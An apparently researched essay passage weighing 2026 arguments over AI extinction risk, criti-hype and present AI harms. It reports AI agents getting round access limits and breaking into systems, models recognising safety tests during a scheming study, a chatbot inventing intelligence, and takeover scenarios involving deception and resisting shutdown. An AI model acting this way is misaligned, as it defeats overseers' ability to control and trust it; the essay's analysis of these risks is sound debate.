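These proofs refute the claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. They also show that a model can keep a long argument coherent without a person correcting each step. OpenAI had built the unit distance model to work on its own for very long periods.

AI's successes in mathematics are much weaker evidence of how well it can act in the world. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can establish whether a proof is right, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Someone trying to seize control of a power grid can't check each step this way, may get only one attempt, and faces opponents who react. Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing stops AI at the human level,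 and point out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go shares the features that help AI in mathematics, because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times.

The jaggedness is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Newport draws. A system with serious weaknesses would not count as superintelligent, but, as Pachocki argues, it could still be dangerous if it surpassed people at enough of the right things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", which could be true even if they are poor at others.

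AI systems' weaknesses support the sceptics' case in one respect, because a plan to take power needs several abilities at once, perhaps hacking, persuasion, logistics and patience. Being very bad at any one of them could ruin the plan. A system could cover some gaps by hiring people or using other software. Whether it could cover all of them depends on the particular abilities involved, and AI's record of mathematical proofs doesn't show that.

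### Seymour's argument that a language model has no goals

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the left-wing writer Richard Seymour disputes the second link in the argument. He thinks such warnings advertise the technology, but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. His technical argument is that the extinction scenario depends on a confusion about the word "goal".

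He writes that a large language model is a fixed function that runs again each time someone uses it. It has no subjectivity, does not actively persist through time, and has no more internal goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. Any goals it did have would be human purposes reflected in its design. Researchers who say that a model "wants" something are at best adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They do this because it predicts well in the circumstances they have tested.

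Seymour accepts talk of an AI system's goals as shorthand. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss function, a measure of the gap between its predictions and the correct answers, and he is willing to call that a goal "with economy". But he says a goal in this sense is only a regularity in the machine's output, "not a real cause". In Bostrom's story, the ascribed goals become real causes and generate further goals. To serve its first goal, the system seeks to preserve itself, prevent changes to its objectives, become more capable, and gather resources. Seymour thinks the whole warning depends on mistaking a pattern that observers describe for a power inside the machine.

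The usual reply is that a machine that reliably brings about a bad outcome is dangerous, whatever it is like inside. In Seymour's own example, a thermostat has no wishes, but if someone opens a window in winter, it keeps the heating on for longer and burns more fuel to offset the lost heat. Its "goal" is more than an observer's description, because the dial setting is a physical part of the device and changing it changes what the heating does. The numbers fixed by training produce a language model's output in a similar way. If the outputs keep converging on some result, something in those numbers is causing that, even if the pattern is called a regularity.

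A system can form subgoals without having an inner life. A chess program protects its queen because it searches for moves that raise its chance of winning. It has no feelings about the queen, and nobody told it to value her as an end in herself. Language models now do something comparable with less well-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept looking for ways round the limits on its access, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Getting round a limit was a means to finishing the task, and OpenAI had not asked for it, so it is hard to describe the behaviour as passively reflecting a human purpose in the design.

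Seymour is right that a language model on its own does not persist between uses, but an AI agent does, because the program around the model records what has happened and includes it in the next request. The warning is about agents, so this part of his description applies to only one component of the system.

The reply therefore answers the objection as Seymour states it. Bensinger and colleagues do not need to win the philosophical argument, because they claim that superintelligence is very likely to "exhibit goal-oriented behavior". Yoshua Bengio's language is closer to what Seymour has in mind. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal that Fortune quoted, he described machines much smarter than people with "their own preservation goals" as a competitor to humanity. His point also holds when restated in terms of behaviour, because a machine that reliably acts to prevent its own shutdown creates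 the same problem for anyone trying to shut it down.

Seymour's objection contains a better one. The intentional stance works in tested circumstances, but the extinction argument depends on it working far outside them. A thermostat pursues one temperature in one house, while the feared system would have to pursue the same unintended outcome for months, through situations its training never covered, as its instructions and surroundings kept changing. Language models can behave very differently when someone rewords a request. A model whose apparent aims shifted like that might cause terrible accidents, but it would struggle to carry out a long secret plan. Nobody knows whether more training will make unintended aims more stable or less stable, and the reply about thermostats doesn't settle the question.

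Seymour also makes the story sound stranger than it has to be by adding a step that most versions don't have. In his telling, the machine defects and then acquires a further goal, "through some obscure process", that requires eliminating humans. In AI 2027, people die because they occupy space and resources that the system is using for something else.

### Hidden aims and tests that models recognise

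The third link has more experimental support than it had a few years ago, but that support is hard to interpret. The Decoder describes a joint study of "scheming" by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. According to the study, it requires a system that strongly pursues goals that differ from its developers'. The researchers tested training methods meant to reduce deceptive behaviour, but also found signs that the models recognised when they were being tested. This makes the results hard to trust, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

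*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, argues that their critics' case is hard to answer because no standard argument or single text unites them. The possibility that a model is concealing something makes the case even harder to answer, and it is where Coxon's warning is most open to the charge of unfalsifiability. If a misbehaving model confirms the fear and a well-behaved model might be hiding something, no observation seems to count against it. One reader commented under the essay that it is unreasonable to insist on empirical evidence and refuse to consider any other kind.

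Whether the charge is fair depends on how often a scheming model would fail tests. Suppose that an honest model would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time and a scheming model 90 percent of the time. One pass would favour honesty by a factor of only 1.1, but a hundred independent passes would favour it by a factor of more than 13,000 (1.1 multiplied by itself 100 times). Testing could therefore provide strong evidence against scheming, as long as scheming models sometimes fail. If a scheming model recognised and passed every test, a hundred passes would provide no evidence of honesty.

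The study is evidence against the claim that concealment is pure fiction. It does not show that a model has ever kept up a hidden plan of its own over months of ordinary use, and Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Tests can detect hidden aims in models that conceal them poorly, but the results become less informative as models get better at concealment and learn to recognise tests. Those who warn of extinction therefore need other evidence, such as an understanding of what goes on inside a model, which Pachocki concedes researchers have only in fragments.

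### From computers to the physical world

Many sceptics find the fourth link the weakest. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied with colleagues how an AI might try to exterminate people, and described the results in Scientific American. They did not rule out extinction. They estimated that a few hundred megatons of certain heat-trapping chemicals, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, would make the Earth too hot for people to live anywhere. But Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons, and be able to persuade people.

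A system could meet the first of these requirements without valuing extinction for its own sake. It would only have to treat people as an obstacle to something else. The second is hard to meet for a program that has to break into everything it needs to control, but easier if people hand over control. In AI 2027, the AI ends up running the factories without having to win a war, because it has made everyone rich and appears trustworthy.

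Companies would need time to build the factories, power stations and robots that could replace human workers. An AI system that killed the people who maintain its electricity supply before it could replace them would soon stop working, so a system capable of planning would presumably wait. The need for human workers is therefore a much better argument against extinction by 2030 than against extinction at some later date. AI 2027 depicts extinction by mid-2030 only by assuming an industrial expansion far faster than any in history.

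Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. If a catastrophe killed 99.99 percent of the world's population, more than 800,000 people would still be alive, many of them in remote places. Marcus has good reason here to doubt that anyone has explained how a machine could annihilate the species. Paul Christiano made a different claim in September, when he announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit. Semafor quotes him as saying that "most people could die". Showing that literal extinction is very unlikely would not refute this claim, which would be true even if a few hundred million people survived.

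### Newport's narrow class of agents

Newport mainly argues that people can stop such systems, because the danger comes from one kind of product that companies have chosen to build.

Newport thinks most AI agents are not dangerous. Millions of software developers use them to write code, and he says nobody worries that these coding agents will misbehave in any alarming way. He believes Hubinger is probably referring to the kind of agent involved in the summer's break-ins when Hubinger says AI could kill everyone.

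Newport gives this kind of agent four properties. It has powerful tools and information for hacking. Its developers have removed the guardrails from its language model, so the model answers requests about dangerous or illegal acts. The program around the model places few or no restrictions on the actions it will carry out, whereas a standard coding agent has long lists of forbidden commands. The agent also runs for very long periods, sometimes days, without human supervision, and never gives up. Newport calls these "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents" and has compared building them to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He proposes that developers stop racing to make them stronger, and writes that Anthropic and OpenAI could do so today with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

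He expects unpredictable models with powerful tools to do serious harm, and thinks they can do so without being superintelligent. But he denies that AI in general is becoming uncontrollable.

Newport's reading of Hubinger is doubtful, since Hubinger was mostly worried about future systems. It is also doubtful that the class is as narrow as Newport suggests. OpenAI says the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose one. It does not describe the model as equipped for hacking or stripped of its guardrails, and staff were using it under monitoring. The model still took enough unwanted actions that the company paused access. The only one of Newport's four properties it clearly had was the ability to work for a very long time.

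Newport offers no figures for his estimate of zero impact on revenue, and it seems plausible only for the first three properties. Companies could probably stop giving hacking tools to unrestricted, unsupervised models at little cost, but long autonomous work is a large part of what they hope to sell. OpenAI says that "the same persistence that makes them useful" gives models doing this work more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

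### The scan of coding traces

To support his contrast between safe and dangerous agents, Newport writes that OpenAI recently scanned "tens of millions" of records of messages between coding agents and their language models and found no high-severity incident.

Zero incidents in a sample does not mean a rate of zero. If serious incidents occur in a fraction *p* of traces, the chance of finding none in *n* independent traces is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean scan leaves open at 95 percent confidence, a statistician sets this chance equal to 5 percent:

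(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With ten million traces, *p*, the rate of serious incidents per session, could be as high as about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion such sessions in a year would produce 300 serious incidents. This limit assumes that the scan detects every incident in the traces. If it misses some, the limit is proportionally higher.

| Traces scanned | Share of incidents the scan would catch | Highest rate still compatible with finding none |
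|---|---|---|
| 10 million | All | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 million | Half | 6 in 10 million |
| 10 million | One in ten | 30 in 10 million |
| 50 million | All | 0.6 in 10 million |
| 50 million | One in ten | 6 in 10 million |

Even the worst rate in the table is low, which supports what Newport says about everyday coding agents. The rate doesn't cover less severe incidents, which the scan may have found. The assumption that the traces are independent is probably too generous, since many must come from the same few models in similar settings. A fault that appears only in the next model, or after two days of continuous work, could be missing from all the traces.

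The sample also contains only coding sessions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Hannah Sheahan (2026) writes that some failures inevitably appear only when models are put to the full range of real uses. A scan of real coding sessions is therefore more valuable than a laboratory test, but applying its result to other work is risky. OpenAI learned this when its long-running model failed in ways that its evaluations at the time had missed. Newport doesn't claim that the scan covers the dangerous class, but his argument needs a clear line between the two classes, and a clean record in one class can't show where that line is.

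### Whether people could stop a dangerous system

The summer's events are some evidence that companies can stop. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the model's failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and in July reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Altman told him that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

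Experts draw opposite conclusions about future systems. LeCun considers failures like July's preventable, and told Axios that although any estimate is a wild guess, doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that nobody could keep control of a superintelligence indefinitely, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers published in early 2026, found that AI systems at that time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at several things, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's July account describes progress on at least two of these, since its model worked for longer than earlier ones and was better at getting past restrictions.

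Newport's remedy also depends on who can build such agents. The program around the model is simple, and anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers, write such a program, and leave it running. If the two leading companies stopped tomorrow, their best models would stay out of such agents, but other people could still build weaker ones. OpenAI's pauses worked because its staff noticed the problem and the models were running on machines the company controlled. Pausing a system that gave no sign of trouble, or had already copied itself somewhere else, would have been much harder.

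## The charge that the warning sells AI and hides present harms

Some critics care less about whether AI could kill everyone than about who gains when people believe it. They make three accusations, each of which needs different evidence. The harshest is that the people giving the warning are lying, but Richard Seymour and Philip Ball, who wrote two of the sharpest attacks on the warning, both say outright that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Others accept that the speakers mean it, but argue that their fear helps the industry by making AI sound immensely powerful. Many also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

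### What criti-hype means

Seymour's essay in Jacobin borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who coined it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics who do this accept a company's claims about its product but call the product terrible instead of wonderful. For example, if a firm claims that its software can read job applicants' emotions, a critic who warns that employers will soon know what everyone feels is promoting the software. If the software doesn't work, the critic has also missed the real problem, which is that applicants are losing jobs because of bad guesses.

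Vinsel seems to have aimed the term "criti-hype" mainly at people outside the technology companies. The podcast notice for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype as a "techno doomerism" that Vice's own technology journalists were fond of. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 text in which Vinsel scolds progressive academics for studying whatever technology is fashionable, even when hardly anyone uses it yet. Seymour applies the term to the companies' employees, which makes the accusation more serious because an employee with shares can profit from the hype and an academic usually can't.

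Seymour writes that people in technology have issued such warnings for years, and that the fear was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, when its backers wanted a rival to Google's DeepMind. The fear also gives AI developers a reason to keep building, since they expect worse people to do so if they stop. On this account, even a sincere warning works as a sales pitch, because listeners conclude that such a powerful machine deserves an enormous share of society's money.

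Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word more harshly, to describe "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". He complains that Coxon and Hubinger gave no evidence and that journalists repeated their round numbers anyway. Jones objects to the prediction of extinction and the way the industry makes it, but he thinks there is a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He worries that after enough exaggerated forecasts the public won't believe a sound one.

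Newport had accused the industry of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies* before Coxon resigned. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is a good argument that AI companies enjoy an indulgence no carmaker would get, but a poor one that they are advertising, because nobody would buy a truck after such a warning.

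### Whether the speakers mean it

Coxon denied in his posts that the warning was a marketing stunt, and he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, which supports his denial. He told Axios that he still owns part of OpenAI, so he would profit if fear made every AI company more valuable. But he also suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which someone hoping to raise the value of his OpenAI shares would be unlikely to propose.

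Messer (2026) suggests a motive besides money. In *The death of humanity*, he argues that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important". He says the same people spent a decade predicting mass unemployment, then moved on to superintelligence in late 2023, when the jobs had not disappeared. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI software to sales teams.

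The dates don't fit the charge that the warning sells AI, because people were worrying about superintelligence before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Alexander links to the 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei worried about companies racing one another and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Messer's theory also doesn't distinguish false warnings from correct ones, because a wish to be important could lie behind either.

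Alexander's other main argument is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics. But LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried at all. If people's statements about extinction depended on their financial interests, one would expect something closer to the opposite.

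The people who resigned in protest are a biased sample, because an engineer who quits after deciding the fear is silly does not make the news. Their resignations are still enough to refute a general accusation of lying. Jensen Huang has hinted at ulterior motives too, but even Nick Couldry, a media scholar who blames the profit motive for much of what is wrong with AI, says the fears "were not hype".

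Chief executives are harder to judge than Coxon because they may be afraid and also see a use for the fear. Amodei's record shows that he didn't invent his concern to sell shares in Anthropic, but it can't show why he voiced it in a particular week. Alexander quotes an anecdote from the New Yorker that suggests fear was not always an obvious way to raise money. In 2017, Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept going back to how the company could raise more money and win.

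### Whether the warning is good for business

Seymour's argument doesn't require anyone to lie, so evidence of sincerity doesn't refute it. It does require the industry to gain more from the warning than it loses, and a rough calculation supports this. An investor who took the 10 percent estimate literally might value a share about a tenth lower, because extinction would end its dividends. If the same investor also came to believe that the company's product would soon do most of the world's work, the share could be worth many times more. On that reasoning the warning is very good for business, provided that customers stay and governments don't act on it.

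Anthropic's chief executive talked about catastrophe for years without driving investors away. The company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it is hard to show that the talk brought in the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the wider boom, that ChatGPT's success attracted investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

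In September and October 2026 the companies treated the warning more as a problem than as an advertisement. Two days after Coxon resigned, Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* that Anthropic was defending its safety record while it prepared to sell shares. AI stocks fell that week, although interest rates and many other factors also move share prices. In October, Elon Musk and Anthropic announced public giveaways worth billions of dollars, which Koopman (2026) presented in *Musk and Anthropic seek to temper AI backlash with billion-dollar giveaways* as an answer to growing hostility. That hostility had other sources besides the warning, including opposition to data centres.

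Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October is a better test, because in it the company addresses the investors whom the warning supposedly excites. The filing, called an S-1, must describe the business and list the risks of owning the shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section is 90 pages long (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the section, about four and a half times as many as in the one Meta wrote before its own share sale.

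Those figures are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Companies list every risk they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out, and most of the 90 pages are unrelated to extinction. Mowshowitz read the document closely and found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

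He also found that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. So Anthropic does offer investors part of what Coxon described, machines that will soon build better machines. It says less about the possibility that everyone might die. This supports a narrower version of Seymour's argument, in which the technology's power attracts money and the danger is something the company has to clear with its lawyers.

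Government attention hurts AI companies more directly. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. It had opened the inquiry during the summer, so break-ins by AI agents are a more likely cause than Coxon's posts.

The executives' words matter more in a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants, and relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and cite company leaders' acknowledgements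 that AI could someday destroy humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the charge as building such technology "knowingly", which will be difficult to deny for a chief executive who has told the public that the product might kill everyone.

The suit may fail, and no court has accepted its claims. But if a company had invented the danger as advertising, it would have given its opponents an admission in return for publicity it hardly needed. The sales argument is most plausible for the years when these companies were small and had to persuade a few rich donors and engineers that their work mattered more than anything else. It is less plausible now that they are famous and regulators are asking questions.

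### What a motive can show

Even if the motive were proven, it would not show whether AI is dangerous. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to force wants to sell you a lock, but he may still be right. The sensible response is to ask someone who doesn't sell locks, or to test the door yourself.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a salesman would warn of a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real, and also 90 percent of the time if it weren't. His warning provides no information about the danger, so a listener should keep believing whatever the other evidence supports. The warning gives no reason to think the danger less likely, yet people draw that conclusion when they dismiss a warning because a company benefits from it.

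Coxon is more credible than someone selling AI, because few people would give up Anthropic shares to repeat something they thought was false. His sacrifice shows how strongly he believes the warning, but not that he is right, since people have given up far more for mistaken beliefs. Several of the best-known sceptics also have a financial interest in AI. Messer sells AI software, LeCun runs an AI company and Huang sells the chips, so disqualifying speakers with a financial interest would exclude them along with the people they criticise.

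### The harms that critics want discussed

In her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) mainly attacks Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had all called for a slowdown in the week after Coxon resigned. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the harms that people already know about, such as those from data centres, the use of AI in war, and AI in schools. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and classroom AI.

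A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that the executives spoke in the week when Coxon's posts were spreading and reporters were asking about them. Coxon had no evident interest in protecting data centres from local opposition. Lennard's point about convenience could still hold, since executives can use a distraction they didn't create.

Branko Marcetic gives the most detailed list of harms in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He begins with a spring 2026 incident that CNN uncovered, in which AI "almost started a war", according to one of CNN's sources. An analyst in a US special operations command used a chatbot to write a report about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off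 before officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

Marcetic's next case is the American attack on a school in Iran, which killed scores of girls. Citing Bloomberg, he writes that US Central Command staff used Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, to cut hours of target selection to a few minutes, and wrongly assumed that it would catch errors in the intelligence. He also blames AI targeting for much of the destruction that Israel caused in Gaza. Outside war, he describes students who have chatbots write their essays and leave university with poorer memories and less able to persist at hard tasks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this "cognitive surrender".

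According to Marcetic, AI did harm in all these cases because it was unreliable and people trusted it anyway, whereas Coxon fears systems that are too capable. The cases make the criti-hype argument more concrete, because an analyst who has heard for years that AI is nearly superhuman may not check its work. But warnings of extinction are probably not the hype responsible. Someone who believes that AI may deceive its makers has an extra reason to check what it writes, and the ship incident happened months before Coxon posted anything.

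Marcetic thinks people should worry about rogue agents and future superintelligence, and he points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten human survival. But he objects to treating catastrophe as something that only a much smarter machine could cause.

Ball's essay for Prospect is mostly about who gets to set the terms of the debate. He gives examples of harm in a column for The New World, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026): fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He wants urgent legislation against these, and cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who has said that claims about existential threats may provide a smokescreen for such dangers, intentionally or not.

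Ball also objects to how news reports assigned blame. They said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" in July, as if it were a criminal with its own plans. He prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a fair criticism of the coverage and of the companies' own language, but it doesn't apply well to Coxon, who named two companies and said that neither was acting responsibly.

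### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is older than Coxon's warning. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an appeal that *Big bang, low bar* examines at length. The argument assumes that attention is scarce enough for one danger to displace another. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested this assumption about how people behave.

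*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 people from Britain and 1,500 from the United States, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not change them to fit the results.

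They split participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate problems, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

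The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, as critics claim, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
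|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The P values are adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four apparent effects could be expected even if the headlines did nothing. Only one result in the table suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as 0.42 of a point less serious, but the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third experiment, those who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as more serious.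 The unadjusted P value there implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference, so any reduction in concern was very small.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs.

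The experiments are weaker evidence about September 2026, because reading five headlines once is not much like weeks of alarming news. Participants can also give every harm a high rating, while editors, legislators and research funders have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that appeared in the month of Coxon's resignation, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Vinsel's complaint about academics who study the wrong technologies also concerns institutions, so a survey of the public could not answer it.

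News coverage is easier to measure than influence, but the share of AI stories about present harms can fall while their number rises. A newspaper might run ten stories a week about AI, eight of them about present harms, and then run thirty a week after a famous warning, ten of them about present harms. The share would fall from 80 percent to 33 percent, but readers would see two more such stories each week. To show that the warning crowded out present harms, a critic would need to find that the number of such stories fell, or that legislators dropped a bill on deepfakes to make time for superintelligence. Lennard, Marcetic and Ball all published their accounts of present harms as part of the argument that Coxon had started.

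In the November lawsuit, fear of extinction and anger about present harms reinforced each other. The plaintiffs include Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group; and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They quote the executives on the end of humanity, but their complaint opens with things that AI agents have allegedly done already, including getting into an Australian government healthcare database, trying to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

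## The argument that fear of AI does more harm than AI

Jensen Huang also thinks talk of extinction does harm, but he worries that it might frighten students, workers and investors away from AI. He runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, and few critics of the warning have a larger audience. Huang denies that AI will end the world and considers it irresponsible to predict that it might, but he accepts safety as a legitimate concern for engineers.

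### Huang's case before the resignation

Huang had been making this argument for months when Coxon resigned. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely", according to Ticong's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* (2025). The following month he complained on another podcast, No Priors, that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He thought this pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In the spring he acknowledged that people who warn of an apocalypse are trying to help, but predicted that their warnings would backfire (Ma, 2026).

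His clearest statement came in July, in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. He called the predictions that AI would end humanity and that it would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger, and that an overreaction in Washington could weaken America's competitive edge. He also suspected that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage".

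### Huang and Trump in September 2026

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were discussing cybersecurity so much because the industry was about to launch products. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that he asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so the security industry had not invented the problem, though it could still profit from it.

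Four days later, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Donald Trump called, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction, according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump added that opposition to AI benefited people who did not want America to succeed, who might be "political people" or China. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang answered.

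Reports differ on how far Huang agreed with Trump. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) says he did agree, but Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that he did not adopt Trump's word "hoax". At the same event, he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that he rejected the predictions as "not grounded in science" but advised any company that felt "out of control" to pause or slow its work. "Hoax" implies that somebody is lying, but Huang accepted Coxon's sincerity and disputed the forecast.

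Huang was less generous towards industry leaders in an interview with CBS News, which released an excerpt by 18 September and broadcast the rest on the 20th. He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%". He could not see why anyone would spread this fear, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Dina, writing before the full broadcast, thought Huang had abandoned his advice about pacing, because in the excerpt he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. The full interview is closer to what he had said on stage four days before the excerpt appeared: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

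Huang gave more detail about what he would do instead in his interview with Ezra Klein, published on 23 September. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he saw two engineering problems in the Hugging Face break-in: containment, which means isolating an agent during tests, and alignment, by which he meant forbidding software to use certain means to its goal. He said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design, while most AI labs put 80 percent into making models more capable. He expected that balance to flip. He also told Klein that "we have to shut the labs down" if nobody could keep such experiments contained.

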